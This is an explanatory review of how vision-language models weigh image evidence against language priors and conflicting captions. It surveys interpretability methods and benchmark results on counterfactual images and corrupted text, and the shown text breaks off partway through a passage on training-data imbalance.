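# How vision-language models resolve conflicts between image evidence and text priors

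## What is a conflict between image and text, and how is it measured?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about scanned documents and medical images, and navigate web pages. A VLM's answer can draw on what the image shows, what the prompt states, and what the model's language component learned in training. These three sources usually agree. For example, if the prompt includes a photograph of a ripe strawberry and a caption calling it red, the image, the caption, and what the model learned about strawberries in training all support the answer "red".

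Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, list noisy sensors, human error, adversarial attacks and mismatches between the evidence and what a model has learned as reasons that image and text conflict. For example, someone may attach last year's caption to this year's photograph, or the camera may capture something unusual. The model still produces one answer, and a reader who sees only that answer usually cannot tell which source it came from.

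### From image to answer

A typical VLM has three parts: a vision encoder, an alignment layer and a language model. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, found this design in the technical reports of all the models they tested. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The alignment layer converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. LLaVA, the open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), does this by multiplying the encoder's output Z by a single trained matrix W, so the language model receives H = WZ. Newer models use a small two-layer network instead. Qwen3-VL's network also merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one image token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

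*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, a widely studied open model, converts image patches into vectors that enter the language model's context the same way word embeddings do.

The language model is a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Part of that output comes from attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The rest comes from an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, cite earlier work that places most factual knowledge in these MLP blocks. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix, which gives every entry in the vocabulary a score, or logit. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities for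 the next token.

When a model sees a picture of a blue strawberry, the color information enters at the positions of the image tokens, while the answer comes out at the last position of the prompt. Only attention heads move information between positions, so image evidence has to pass through them. The model stores the fact that strawberries are red in its weights and can retrieve it without an image. Finding the relevant heads means searching through 1,024 in LLaVA-NeXT-7B (32 layers of 32) and 768 in Gemma3-12B (48 layers of 16), the two models that Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*.

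Some newer models feed image features into the language model more than once. Qwen3-VL does this with a mechanism called DeepStack, which adds features at the first three layers, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026). *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the original DeepStack starts with one coarse view of 576 tokens and then adds close-up crops, so its later entries bring in new detail. Qwen's later entries keep the same grid and number of tokens, but take their features from other depths of the encoder. Most of the conflict research that looks inside models used older designs in which the image enters once, so its layer numbers may not apply to these newer models.

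### One strawberry, two conflicts

A photograph of a strawberry with the fruit recoloured blue is a counterfactual image, one that someone has made or chosen to contradict common knowledge. There is a knowledge conflict because the image evidence supports "blue" while the language prior, meaning the answer the model favours from training alone, is still "red". The strawberry comes from Visual CounterFact, a dataset of such pictures that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built in *Pixels Versus Priors*.

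A knowledge conflict exists only if the model has the prior, which researchers can check by removing the image. Ortu and colleagues gave their two models the words "The wolf is howling at the" without a picture. LLaVA-NeXT assigned "moon" a probability of 78%, and Gemma3 assigned it practically 100%. A picture of a wolf howling at the sun would therefore conflict with a prior that both models have.

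If a prompt pairs a picture of a blue strawberry with a caption that calls it green, the caption is a prompt claim, a statement about the image made in the prompt. Its disagreement with the picture is a prompt conflict. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) used the simplest form, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". Other groups write a whole passage that supports the wrong answer.

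The two conflicts differ in where the answer that competes with the image comes from. "Green" is in the prompt, where an attention head can copy it, while "red", the prior's answer, appears nowhere in the input. The caption deliberately uses "green" to keep these two sources distinct. If it read "a red strawberry", the prior and the prompt would both favor "red", and that answer would not show which of them had produced it.

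Words printed inside the picture belong to neither type. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed models the word RED in blue ink. Both cues were image evidence, so the conflict lay within the image.

### The question decides which answer is right

Following the image is not always correct, and following the text is not always a mistake.

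| Input | Question | Right answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue strawberry | What colour is this strawberry? | Blue | Image |
| Blue strawberry | What colour is a strawberry usually? | Red | Training |
| Blue strawberry, caption "a green strawberry" | What colour is this strawberry? | Blue | Image |
| Blue strawberry, caption "a green strawberry" | What colour does the caption give? | Green | Prompt |

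Experiments differ in which answer, if either, they treat as correct. Golovanevsky and colleagues ask both of the first two questions about the same picture, with "most strawberries" in place of "usually", so they can count errors in either direction. Hua and colleagues ask either what is in the image or what the caption says, and count it as an error when the model reports the other one. Barua and colleagues treat neither answer as correct. They give the model a picture of a clear blue sky, a passage about an overcast grey one and the question "What color is the sky?", and record only which source its answer follows.

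*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) takes a fourth approach. It uses questions from existing visual question sets, where the correct answer is already fixed, and pairs them with three kinds of text: matching text that leads to the right answer, corrupted text that leads to a wrong one, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The matching text is needed because a model that ignored all text would score very well if every text were false. Frequently following the text is harmless when the text matches the correct answer but damaging when it is corrupted, so a result such as "follows the text 60% of the time" cannot be interpreted without knowing the question and which source was right.

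### Counting answers

The simplest measure is a count of how often a model's answers agree with each source. If a model answers 100 conflicting examples, 54 answers might agree with the text, 36 with the image and 10 with neither. Deng and colleagues define a text preference ratio, which divides the number of answers that agree with the text by the number that agree with either source. Here it is 54/(54 + 36), or 60%. Zhang and colleagues use the proportion that agree with the image instead, which they call the Vision Ratio. Here it is 40%. Both ratios measure modality preference, which is how strongly a model favours one source's answer over the other's. A preference for the text is called text dominance.

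The two groups select their examples differently, so a 60% from one study is not directly comparable with a 40% from the other, even though the two ratios look like mirror images. Deng and colleagues ask the model each question with the image alone and with the text alone, and keep only the examples on which the two answers differ. "Following the image" therefore means repeating the model's image-only answer, whether or not it is right. Zhang and colleagues start from fixed answers that human annotators have checked, and confirm that every model gets over 95% right from either source alone. They also ask each two-option question twice with the options swapped, and discard any example on which the model changes its answer.

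Both ratios also leave out answers that match neither source, which can hide large differences between models. On general visual questions with corrupted text, Deng and colleagues measured almost the same text preference ratio for GPT-4o (27%) and the open model Qwen2-VL-7B (29%), but GPT-4o kept 90% of its original accuracy and Qwen2-VL-7B only 59%. Much of that gap probably comes from answers that matched neither source, so it is useful to report the raw shares as well.

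### Measuring how close the decision was

A tally treats a narrow win and a landslide alike. The scores behind the answer carry more information. Suppose that, when asked about this strawberry, the model gives "blue" a score of 3.5 and "red" a score of 2.0. The logit difference is 1.5. Softmax makes each word's probability proportional to e raised to its score, so the ratio of the two probabilities is e^1.5, about 4.5 to 1, and blue's part of the probability that the two words share is

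1 / (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.82.

The 82% is blue's share of the combined probability of "blue" and "red". If the two words together hold 60% of the total probability, with the rest spread over "purple", "the" and thousands of others, then "blue" has about 49% of the total and "red" about 11%. The logit difference ignores all those other words, so it cleanly compares the two answers but doesn't show whether the model would actually produce either one.

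Barua and colleagues define modality preference on the same scale. With *t* for the text, *v* for the image and *q* for the question, it is

s = log [ P(text answer | *t*, *v*, *q*) / P(image answer | *t*, *v*, *q*) ].

For one-token answers, *s* is exactly the difference between the two logits, because the softmax denominator cancels. Every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so they average the log-probability over the tokens for longer answers. A positive *s* favours the text. If the caption in the strawberry example raised the logit for "green" to 2.5 while "blue" stayed at 3.5, *s* would be −1, and the same conversion would give the text answer 27% of the pair's probability.

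Experiments that alter the model's internals can also be measured by their flip rate, the share of examples in which the alteration changes the answer. The flip rate depends on how large the original answer's lead was. An intervention that cuts blue's lead from 1.5 to 0.1 doesn't change the answer, while one that shifts the lead by only 0.2 can change it if the lead was 0.1.

The result also depends on which examples the researchers include. Lietzow and colleagues keep only pictures for which the unmodified model answers both questions correctly, such as "blue" for the strawberry shown and "red" for strawberries usually. This is sensible because an intervention can't disrupt a behaviour the model never showed. But when asked for the usual colour of an object whose picture contradicted it, LLaVA-NeXT 7B answered correctly only 21.7% of the time, so a flip rate for that model covers at most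 about a fifth of the pictures.

### Four ways of looking inside

The measures so far need only the model's output. To find where inside a model a conflict is resolved, researchers read or change the model's activations, the intermediate vectors it computes. This requires an open model, and in practice a fairly small one. The results on layers and attention heads come almost entirely from models of about 3 to 12 billion parameters. Lietzow and colleagues warn that larger models may develop different strategies.

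**The logit lens** treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. It applies the model's final normalisation σ and output matrix W to the residual stream *h* at, say, layer 20. The result, W(σ(*h*)), gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. Golovanevsky and colleagues, who call the technique early decoding, use it to track the scores of "red" and "blue" from layer to layer. Ortu and colleagues apply it separately to the outputs of attention blocks, MLP blocks and single heads.

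The model itself never runs its output layer at layer 20, so even if "red" leads there, later layers may not use it. The evidence is a correlation. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that when a layer's activations predict a behaviour, this shows that the behaviour can be decoded from that layer, not that the layer produces it. The lens can also miss a head that resolves the conflict by changing what later heads read, without ever writing a colour word itself.

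**Activation patching** replaces one component's activation with its value from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves an activation from the Louvre run, inserts it into the Colosseum run, and checks how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Lietzow and colleagues keep the blue strawberry the same and vary the question, so the two runs differ in which source the answer should come from.

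They score the effect by how much of the gap between the runs the patch closes. With Δ for the score of "red" minus the score of "blue",

R = (Δ after patching − Δ of the receiving run) / (Δ of the source run − Δ of the receiving run).

In the run about this strawberry, Δ is 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5. Suppose Δ is +2.0 in the run about strawberries in general. A researcher copies one head's output from the first run into the second, and the second run's Δ falls to 0.6. Then R = (0.6 − 2.0)/(−1.5 − 2.0) = 0.4. Copying the head's output closes 40% of the gap in Δ between the two runs, and the answer is still "red".

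Patching of this kind tests whether a component is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Under the strict textbook definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a component is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A real patch shows less than that, because the rest of the network is still running. A late component also carries the results of earlier layers, so restoring it can restore the answer even when the important step happened several layers earlier. The method detects only what differs between the two runs, so it misses whatever recognises the strawberry as a strawberry in both.

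**Ablation** tests whether a component is necessary by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the answer "red" disappears when a head is removed, the model needed that head, at least on those prompts. Patching can also test necessity when it runs in the opposite direction, copying an activation from a run that lacks the behaviour into a run that has it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not equivalent. Suppose "red" depends on two heads. If the model needs both, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, but removing either one breaks it. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but removing only one changes nothing.

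The second arrangement occurs in some language models, which have backup heads that do little until another head fails and then take over part of its job. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would have made the original head look far less important than it was. Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is, because later layers may never have received a vector of zeros, and the answer can change because the model is damaged. Running the same ablation under the other question, as Lietzow and colleagues do, is a useful check, since general damage should disrupt both answers. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that ablation and patching results both depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference inputs, and that papers often don't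 state these choices.

A successful patch can mislead because it may change the output through a dormant pathway, one the unmodified model was not using. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites work in which this happened, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the absence of such pathways among the assumptions that patching studies rely on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, recommends combining four tests: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, the effect should carry over to new examples, and patches to unrelated components should do nothing. Passing all four justifies some confidence in a study's result, but does not rule out that another set of heads could do the same job.

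**Steering vectors** push the model in a chosen direction. Golovanevsky and colleagues show a model many counterfactual images, each with a question about "this" object and a question about "most" objects of its kind. At a given layer they take the vector at the last token under each question, subtract the second from the first, and average over all the images:

S = average of (*h* under "this" − *h* under "most").

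Adding S to the last token's vector over a run of consecutive layers pushes answers towards the image, and subtracting it pushes them towards the prior. When this works, it shows that the direction is enough to shift the answer at those layers and on that kind of prompt. It does not identify the heads that determine the answer in an ordinary run, as Lietzow and colleagues object. The average also includes every other difference between the two questions. For example, "this strawberry" and "most strawberries" differ in grammar as well as in whether they call for an answer from the image or the prior.

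## What do models answer when the image contradicts what they have learned?

Years before today's VLMs existed, researchers found language priors in visual question answering (VQA) systems, which answer written questions about pictures. Early systems could score well while largely ignoring the picture, because they could often guess the answer from the question's wording and how common each answer was. For example, if "tennis" is the usual answer to questions that begin "What sport is", a system that always answers them with "tennis" will often be right.

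Two datasets were meant to stop models from scoring well by giving common answers without using the image. VQA v2, which Goyal, Khot and colleagues released in 2017, pairs a question with two similar images that have different answers, so a model that ignores the image can get at most one of the two right. In VQA-CP, which Agrawal, Batra and colleagues released in 2018, the common answers to a type of question differ between training and test. If "tennis" is the most common answer in training and "skiing" is the most common in the test, a model that habitually answers "tennis" scores lower.

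Both datasets target habits that a system learns from one set of training questions. But a modern VLM starts from a language model that has already been trained on text. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* that the image-text data used to fine-tune a VLM is several orders of magnitude smaller than that text. The prior that strawberries are red comes from the language model, and rebalancing the visual questions doesn't remove it.

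### Answering without the image

Models can answer many benchmark questions correctly without seeing the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Sometimes the wording leaves only one plausible option, and sometimes the question tests general knowledge that doesn't depend on the picture.

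*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a similar check with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five models answered 4,751 questions with and without the image. Without it, at least one model was right on 2,190 questions (46%). The paper warns that this count means little for yes-no and multiple-choice questions. If five models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 76% of the time with four options and 97% of the time with two. GPT-5.5 returned an empty answer to 79% of the questions when the image was missing.

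The accuracy that models gain from seeing the image is more informative. This gain ranged from 1.2 percentage points on a set of medical exam questions (MedXpertQA-MM) to 77.3 points on questions about scanned documents (DocVQA). A small gain is ambiguous, though, because the text alone may be enough to answer the questions, or the model may be unable to use the image.

Some questions can't be answered reliably without the image. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only about 1% to 9% without it. Such low scores can still understate what the language model knows, because a VLM usually receives an image. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA consistently did worse on ordinary text questions than Vicuna, the language model inside it.

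These checks show when a model can do without the picture. They don't show what it answers when the picture disagrees with its prior.

### Tests that set the picture against the prior

Early tests of this kind relied on yes-no questions. *HallusionBench* (2023) has 1,129 questions about 346 figures, including charts, maps and famous illusions, arranged in 455 control pairs. Some figures are edited versions of others, and according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, the true and falsified versions test whether a model's answers are consistent. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) lists a top score on HallusionBench of 31.4%, by GPT-4V, a model from 2023. Guessing would get about half of single yes-no questions right, so the scoring probably gives credit only when a model answers a whole group of related questions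 correctly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Insight Over Sight*, automated the search for conflicts. They took common phrases for people, actions and places from a collection of commonsense statements and looked for a target *T*, such as an action, that rarely goes with a context *C*, such as a person in a place. Their measure was normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*T*; *C*) = log₂ [ P(*T*, *C*) / (P(*T*) P(*C*)) ] / −log₂ P(*T*, *C*).

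It is positive when the two occur together more often than by chance and negative when they do so less often. A language model, Vicuna-1.5-13B, supplied the probabilities. An image generator then drew the unlikely scenes, such as a waitress signing a bill in a kitchen. After human reviewers removed bad pictures, 374 images and 1,122 questions remained.

To check that the priors existed, Liu and colleagues asked nine models, without showing them the picture, whether common sense allowed each scene. The models answered no in 80.5% (GPT-4o) to 99.2% (LLaVA-1.5-13B) of cases. With the picture, their answers mostly followed what it showed. GPT-4o answered 89.9% of the questions correctly, and the best open model, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, answered 84.6% correctly. Across all nine models, about 18% of answers followed prior knowledge. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and most of the scenes are odd rather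 than impossible.

Accuracy depended heavily on the format of the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 96.8% of open questions ("What is the waitress doing in the kitchen?") but only 56.4% of yes-no questions ("Is the waitress in the kitchen signing a bill?"). Liu and colleagues also report a memorization ratio, which is the share of answers that match the prior, out of all answers that match either the prior or the image. Claude's ratio was 43.6% on yes-no questions and under 2% on open ones. The correct answer to these yes-no questions is "yes", so every "no" counts as following the prior, even if the model just couldn't make out the bill.

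Luo and colleagues built stronger priors into their benchmark, ViLP. Each of its 300 questions comes with three generated pictures. One fits the answer the text suggests, and the other two require a different answer. For example, the model may have to name the shape of a soccer ball drawn as a torus. A true general fact before the question suggests the usual answer even more strongly. Without a picture, GPT-4o gave the usual answer 92.3% of the time and never gave the answers the two unusual pictures required.

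With the unusual pictures, GPT-4o scored 66.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 70.0% and LLaVA-1.5-13B 35.3%, while people scored 98.3%. GPT-4o therefore gave the answer shown in the picture about two times in three, even though it nearly always gave the usual answer when it had only the text of the question. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

### When the question is "how many?"

Vo and colleagues found that models did far worse at counting. They changed one element of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They tested five commercial models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini). All five scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers gave the familiar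 count. They later tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, which reached 30.72%.

| What the models had to judge | Accuracy, five models | Familiar answer, five models | Accuracy, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs on animals with one extra | 2.1% | 94.1% | 4.8% |
| Elements of car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% | 15.0% |
| Stars or stripes on flags | 9.3% | 88.9% | 25.8% |
| Pieces on chess and xiangqi boards | 26.3% | 67.9% | 84.7% |
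| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4% | 43.5% | 18.2% |

The 17.05% average overstates how well the models did because it includes the illusion questions. Guessing gives 50% on these yes-no questions, and their row also includes the original illusions, for which the well-known answer is correct. The other six tasks average 11.4%. On the modified illusions alone, the five models averaged 23.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, scoring higher on the modified illusions (65.9%) than on the originals (42.7%).

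Vo and colleagues also asked yes-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about an image of a five-legged animal. The models usually answered "yes", so their accuracy was 25.1%. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the typical mistake was to answer "no". A bias towards what is usually true can explain both results, but a general tendency to agree or to disagree can't.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) found the same gap in counting. GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original pictures but only 15.1% on edited ones, where 84.5% of its answers followed the prior. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 84.1% to 19.5%. Other kinds of edit caused less trouble. When asked whether something was present, GPT-5 scored 57.7% on edited pictures, and on edited industrial images it scored 85.1%, higher than its 72.6% on the originals. Both models date from 2025, and OpenAI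 and Anthropic have since released newer ones, so these scores may not reflect what current models can do.

### Why do colours and counts come out differently?

Models make the opposite mistake in colour tests. When asked what colour an object usually is, they often give the unusual colour shown in the picture. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, for example, scored low on such questions in the experiments by Lietzow and colleagues. A picture of a blue strawberry can therefore override the prior about strawberries in general, even though models usually stick to the prior when asked about a pictured puma with five legs.

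Part of the difference is probably due to how visible the change is. Recolouring a strawberry changes every patch that the fruit covers, whereas an extra leg takes up only a few patches and looks much like the legs beside it. Comparisons within the tests fit this explanation. The five models that Vo and colleagues tested scored 17.6% on shoe logos but 0.4% on car logos, which take up less of the picture. They scored 11.8% on counting the stars on flags, which stand apart, and 4.5% on counting the stripes, which touch. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, models did better on odd places (85.2%), which fill the background, than on odd actions (73.9%), which may depend on the position of a hand.

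But small size can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 counted 84.7% of the altered chess positions correctly, even though a missing pawn is not an obvious change. Raising the resolution from 384 to 1,152 pixels lifted the five models' average only from 15.4% to 18.3%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because rescaling a picture gives a leg more pixels without changing its share of the picture. The human results are more convincing. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.8% of the time, and those who saw it for only 0.2 seconds were correct 50% of the time.

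Specialised models also did much better on the same animals. Moondream-2B, a small open model whose counting function outputs the coordinates of each item, scored 74.4%. Molmo-72B scored 90.1% on the animal questions where it pointed at objects. The legs are therefore visible enough for some VLMs to count.

The rest of the image also affects the answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1% and familiar answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. They conclude that the background prompts the model to give the familiar answer. But a picture reduced to a few legs has less clutter as well as fewer signs that it shows a puma, so the altered detail may also have been easier to see. A second experiment separates the two explanations better. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture makes the subject easier to recognise without changing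 the altered detail. Average accuracy fell from 17.1% to 12.6%, a modest drop that poor visibility wouldn't explain.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger priors produce more familiar answers. Among open models, Vo and colleagues found that the larger version gave more familiar answers in both families they compared. The rate was 52.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 67.9% for the 72B model, and 59.0% for Pixtral-12B and 72.3% for the 124B model. They suggest that larger models have memorised more and so have stronger priors. Accuracy changed little, however, falling from 16.6% to 13.9% in the first family and rising from 12.2% to 13.6% in the second. Some of the larger models' additional familiar answers therefore replaced other wrong answers.

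ViLP tests the effect of a stronger prior more directly, because Luo and colleagues ran it with and without a fact that suggests the usual answer. Without a picture, GPT-4o gave the usual answer 92.3% of the time with the fact and 71.3% without it. As expected, LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on the unusual pictures fell from 41.5% to 35.3% when the fact was included. But GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 66.2%, so strengthening the prior did not make it follow the prior more often. Luo and colleagues think the fact helps a stronger model identify what the question is about.

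The patterned grids also count against an explanation based only on memorised facts, because they show that a regular pattern can mislead a model much as a familiar animal can. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so no model had learned how many circles the odd cell should contain. Even so, 43.5% of the models' answers matched the number suggested by the surrounding pattern.

The wording of the prompt had little effect on counting, except in the Molmo models. Telling the five models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised their average score by 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answer raised it by 2.7. Telling them to locate each leg before counting raised their average on the animal images by 0.7 points. "Count the legs" worked better than "How many legs?" for the Molmo models, by about 16 points, because it made them use their pointing ability more often,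 but the difference was 1.2 points for the five commercial models.

Asking for reasoning didn't reliably help either. Liu and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on yes-no questions from 74.9% to 66.0%, and their case studies suggest that models use common sense to explain away the odd scene. In the counting tests, as the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to around 40% on some questions and then fell. This is only a correlation, and models may reason longer about harder pictures.

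The colour and counting results probably differ because of both the size of the altered feature and how directly a model can read it. A large feature that can be read directly, such as the colour of a strawberry, tends to appear in the answer even when the question doesn't ask for it. When the feature is small and takes several steps to establish, the model answers with what is usual for the subject. ViLP fits this explanation, since GPT-4o had a very strong prior on its questions and still followed the picture most of the time. But the colour and counting results come from different models and questions. A cleaner test would ask the same models for both the shown and the usual value of each feature, while varying how much of the picture the feature fills.

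### A familiar answer can also be a guess

When a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, it may have detected the fifth leg but answered from its prior anyway, or it may have failed to detect the leg and guessed four, which is a sensible guess about a dog. Counting how often models give the familiar answer can't distinguish these cases.

The perfect scores on the original pictures don't show that the models can count legs, because a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without counting. Vo and colleagues ran a better control on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. It told five rectangles from four, a task with no familiar animal to suggest an answer, with 65.5% accuracy. Its accuracy at telling five-legged animals from four-legged ones was 49.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The prior seems to have lowered accuracy, but this model was also poor at counting plain shapes.

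Removing the background cut the commercial models' familiar answers by 40.6 points but raised correct ones by only 21.1, so nearly half of the lost familiar answers became different wrong answers. Many of the models' counts were still wrong with the prior weakened, which suggests that the prior was not the only source of error.

In the other experiment, Vo and colleagues showed two models labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of familiar answers from o4-mini fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, so most of its answers were neither the familiar number nor the right one. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but "five" was easy to guess without looking at the image, because the hint ruled out four and one of the examples had five legs.

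The choice of pictures adds another uncertainty. *CounterCount* (2026), a newer counting benchmark, argues that earlier tests often mix several causes of error, for instance by using a leading question or a scene that makes no sense. It tests whether models report the number of parts, such as ears or wheels, that the picture shows or the number the object usually has. It also marks where the relevant parts are in the image, which it presents as an advantage over benchmarks that don't. Researchers can use these marks to check whether an error coincides with a failure to use the right region.

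The speed test with people shows how similar the two kinds of error can look. When people saw the altered animals for 0.2 seconds, 34% of their answers were the familiar number, compared with 5% when they had two seconds. Without enough time to look, they presumably fell back on what they knew about animals. A VLM could be doing the same, even though Vo and colleagues found that the vision encoder of LLaVA-OneVision-S did carry information about the extra leg.

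## What do models answer when the prompt contradicts the image?

Models often repeat a false claim in the prompt even when the image contradicts it, but how often depends on the model, the task and the wording. The claim may come from a caption, a retrieved passage, the code behind a web page or the user. Some models make the opposite mistake and describe the image when asked about the caption.

### A false description beside the picture

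Deng and colleagues, who call text dominance "blind faith in text", tested ten models on 5,500 questions. They took 1,000 each from VQAv2 (everyday photographs), DocVQA (scanned documents) and MathVista (maths problems with figures). For the other 2,500, the models had to identify the brand a phishing page imitates from a screenshot and the page's HTML.

For the first three tasks, GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted texts. One picture shows a pizza topped with green pepper, and the model has to name the green vegetable. The matching text mentions slices of green pepper, and the corrupted text mentions broccoli florets. To check the texts, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the VQAv2 questions without the images. It answered 90% correctly from the matching texts and 18% from the corrupted ones. In the main test, a sentence before each text warned the model that the text might contain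 errors.

The table shows each model's accuracy (%) without any added text, followed by its accuracy with corrupted text.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Maths | Brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 → 68.2 | 87.0 → 84.6 | 56.3 → 49.3 | 90.2 → 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 70.8 | 85.0 → 73.6 | 58.9 → 41.2 | 88.7 → 89.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 → 51.6 | 69.4 → 38.2 | 52.3 → 23.9 | 88.8 → 84.8 |
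| Claude Haiku | 50.1 → 25.5 | 68.8 → 40.2 | 41.0 → 19.8 | 84.4 → 78.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 → 50.8 | 90.5 → 57.5 | 55.4 → 28.9 | 89.7 → 86.5 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 → 49.3 | 74.0 → 38.4 | 44.9 → 32.9 | 87.4 → 41.4 |
| Phi-3.5 | 75.7 → 35.2 | 78.2 → 50.5 | 43.1 → 22.2 | 84.4 → 60.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 → 42.9 | 64.0 → 15.1 | 34.0 → 21.7 | 66.3 → 53.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.0 → 37.6 | 57.7 → 11.0 | 36.2 → 20.6 | 83.0 → 60.0 |
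| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 → 28.7 | 53.6 → 10.0 | 35.8 → 19.7 | 78.6 → 55.3 |

A model that scores well on ordinary visual questions can still be misled by corrupted text. Qwen2-VL-7B had the best scores on photographs and documents before corrupted text was introduced, and the corrupted text made it miss about another third of all questions in each category. The text preference ratio on photographs ranged from 9.6% for Claude Sonnet to 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

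Claude Sonnet's resistance to the text also lowered its accuracy when the text matched the image. It scored 84% on the photograph questions from the matching text alone, but only 78% when it also had the image. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which followed almost any relevant text, scored 92% with matching text.

The brand results probably make the models look safer than they are. Deng and colleagues corrupted the HTML by inserting an invented brand, MobrisPremier, but in the example they print, the remaining text still includes the real brand, Adobe, twice. A model could therefore find the right answer in the HTML without using the screenshot. Irrelevant text also did unexpected damage. A random Wikipedia passage lowered no model's accuracy on photographs by more than about 3 points, but when Wikipedia sentences replaced the HTML, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on brands fell from 79% to 16%.

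### Five things that shift the preference

Telling the models to focus on the image instead of the text helped a little. It lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%. It also raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with corrupted photograph descriptions from 28.7% to 34.3%, still far below the 79.5% that model scored without text.

Larger language models did somewhat better. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the ratio with corrupted text fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 74.4% at 13 billion and 67.6% at 34 billion. The smallest model followed matching text about as often (86.3%) as corrupted text, so it barely distinguished true text from false. The 13-billion model followed matching text 12 points more often than corrupted text, and the gap was no larger for the 34-billion model.

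Deng and colleagues also ranked passages unrelated to the picture by how well their words matched the question, and found that models followed higher-ranked passages more often. For Molmo-7B-D, the top-ranked passages produced a ratio above 10%. This is a concern for systems that retrieve documents by similarity to the question, because they find the kind of passage most likely to mislead the model.

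Phi-3.5 also followed the text more often when it came before the image, whether the text was matching, corrupted or irrelevant. Deng and colleagues suggest that VLMs inherit this sensitivity to position from their language models.

The last factor was certainty, measured as the average probability a model assigned to the tokens of its own answer when given only the text or only the image. Given both, models tended to follow the text when they had been certain of the text and uncertain of the image, and to follow the image in the reverse case. When they had been uncertain of both, their answer often matched neither. "Blind faith" may therefore be partly a response to whichever source offers the stronger evidence, a possibility the next section examines.

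### A theory about training data, and a remedy

Deng and colleagues trace text dominance to an imbalance in training data. Suppose a model trains on N text-only examples and M examples with images. Under several assumptions about the network and its training, they derive upper bounds on its expected errors, which in simplified form are

error on text ≲ *a*(text) + [M / (N + M)] *c* + *g*,

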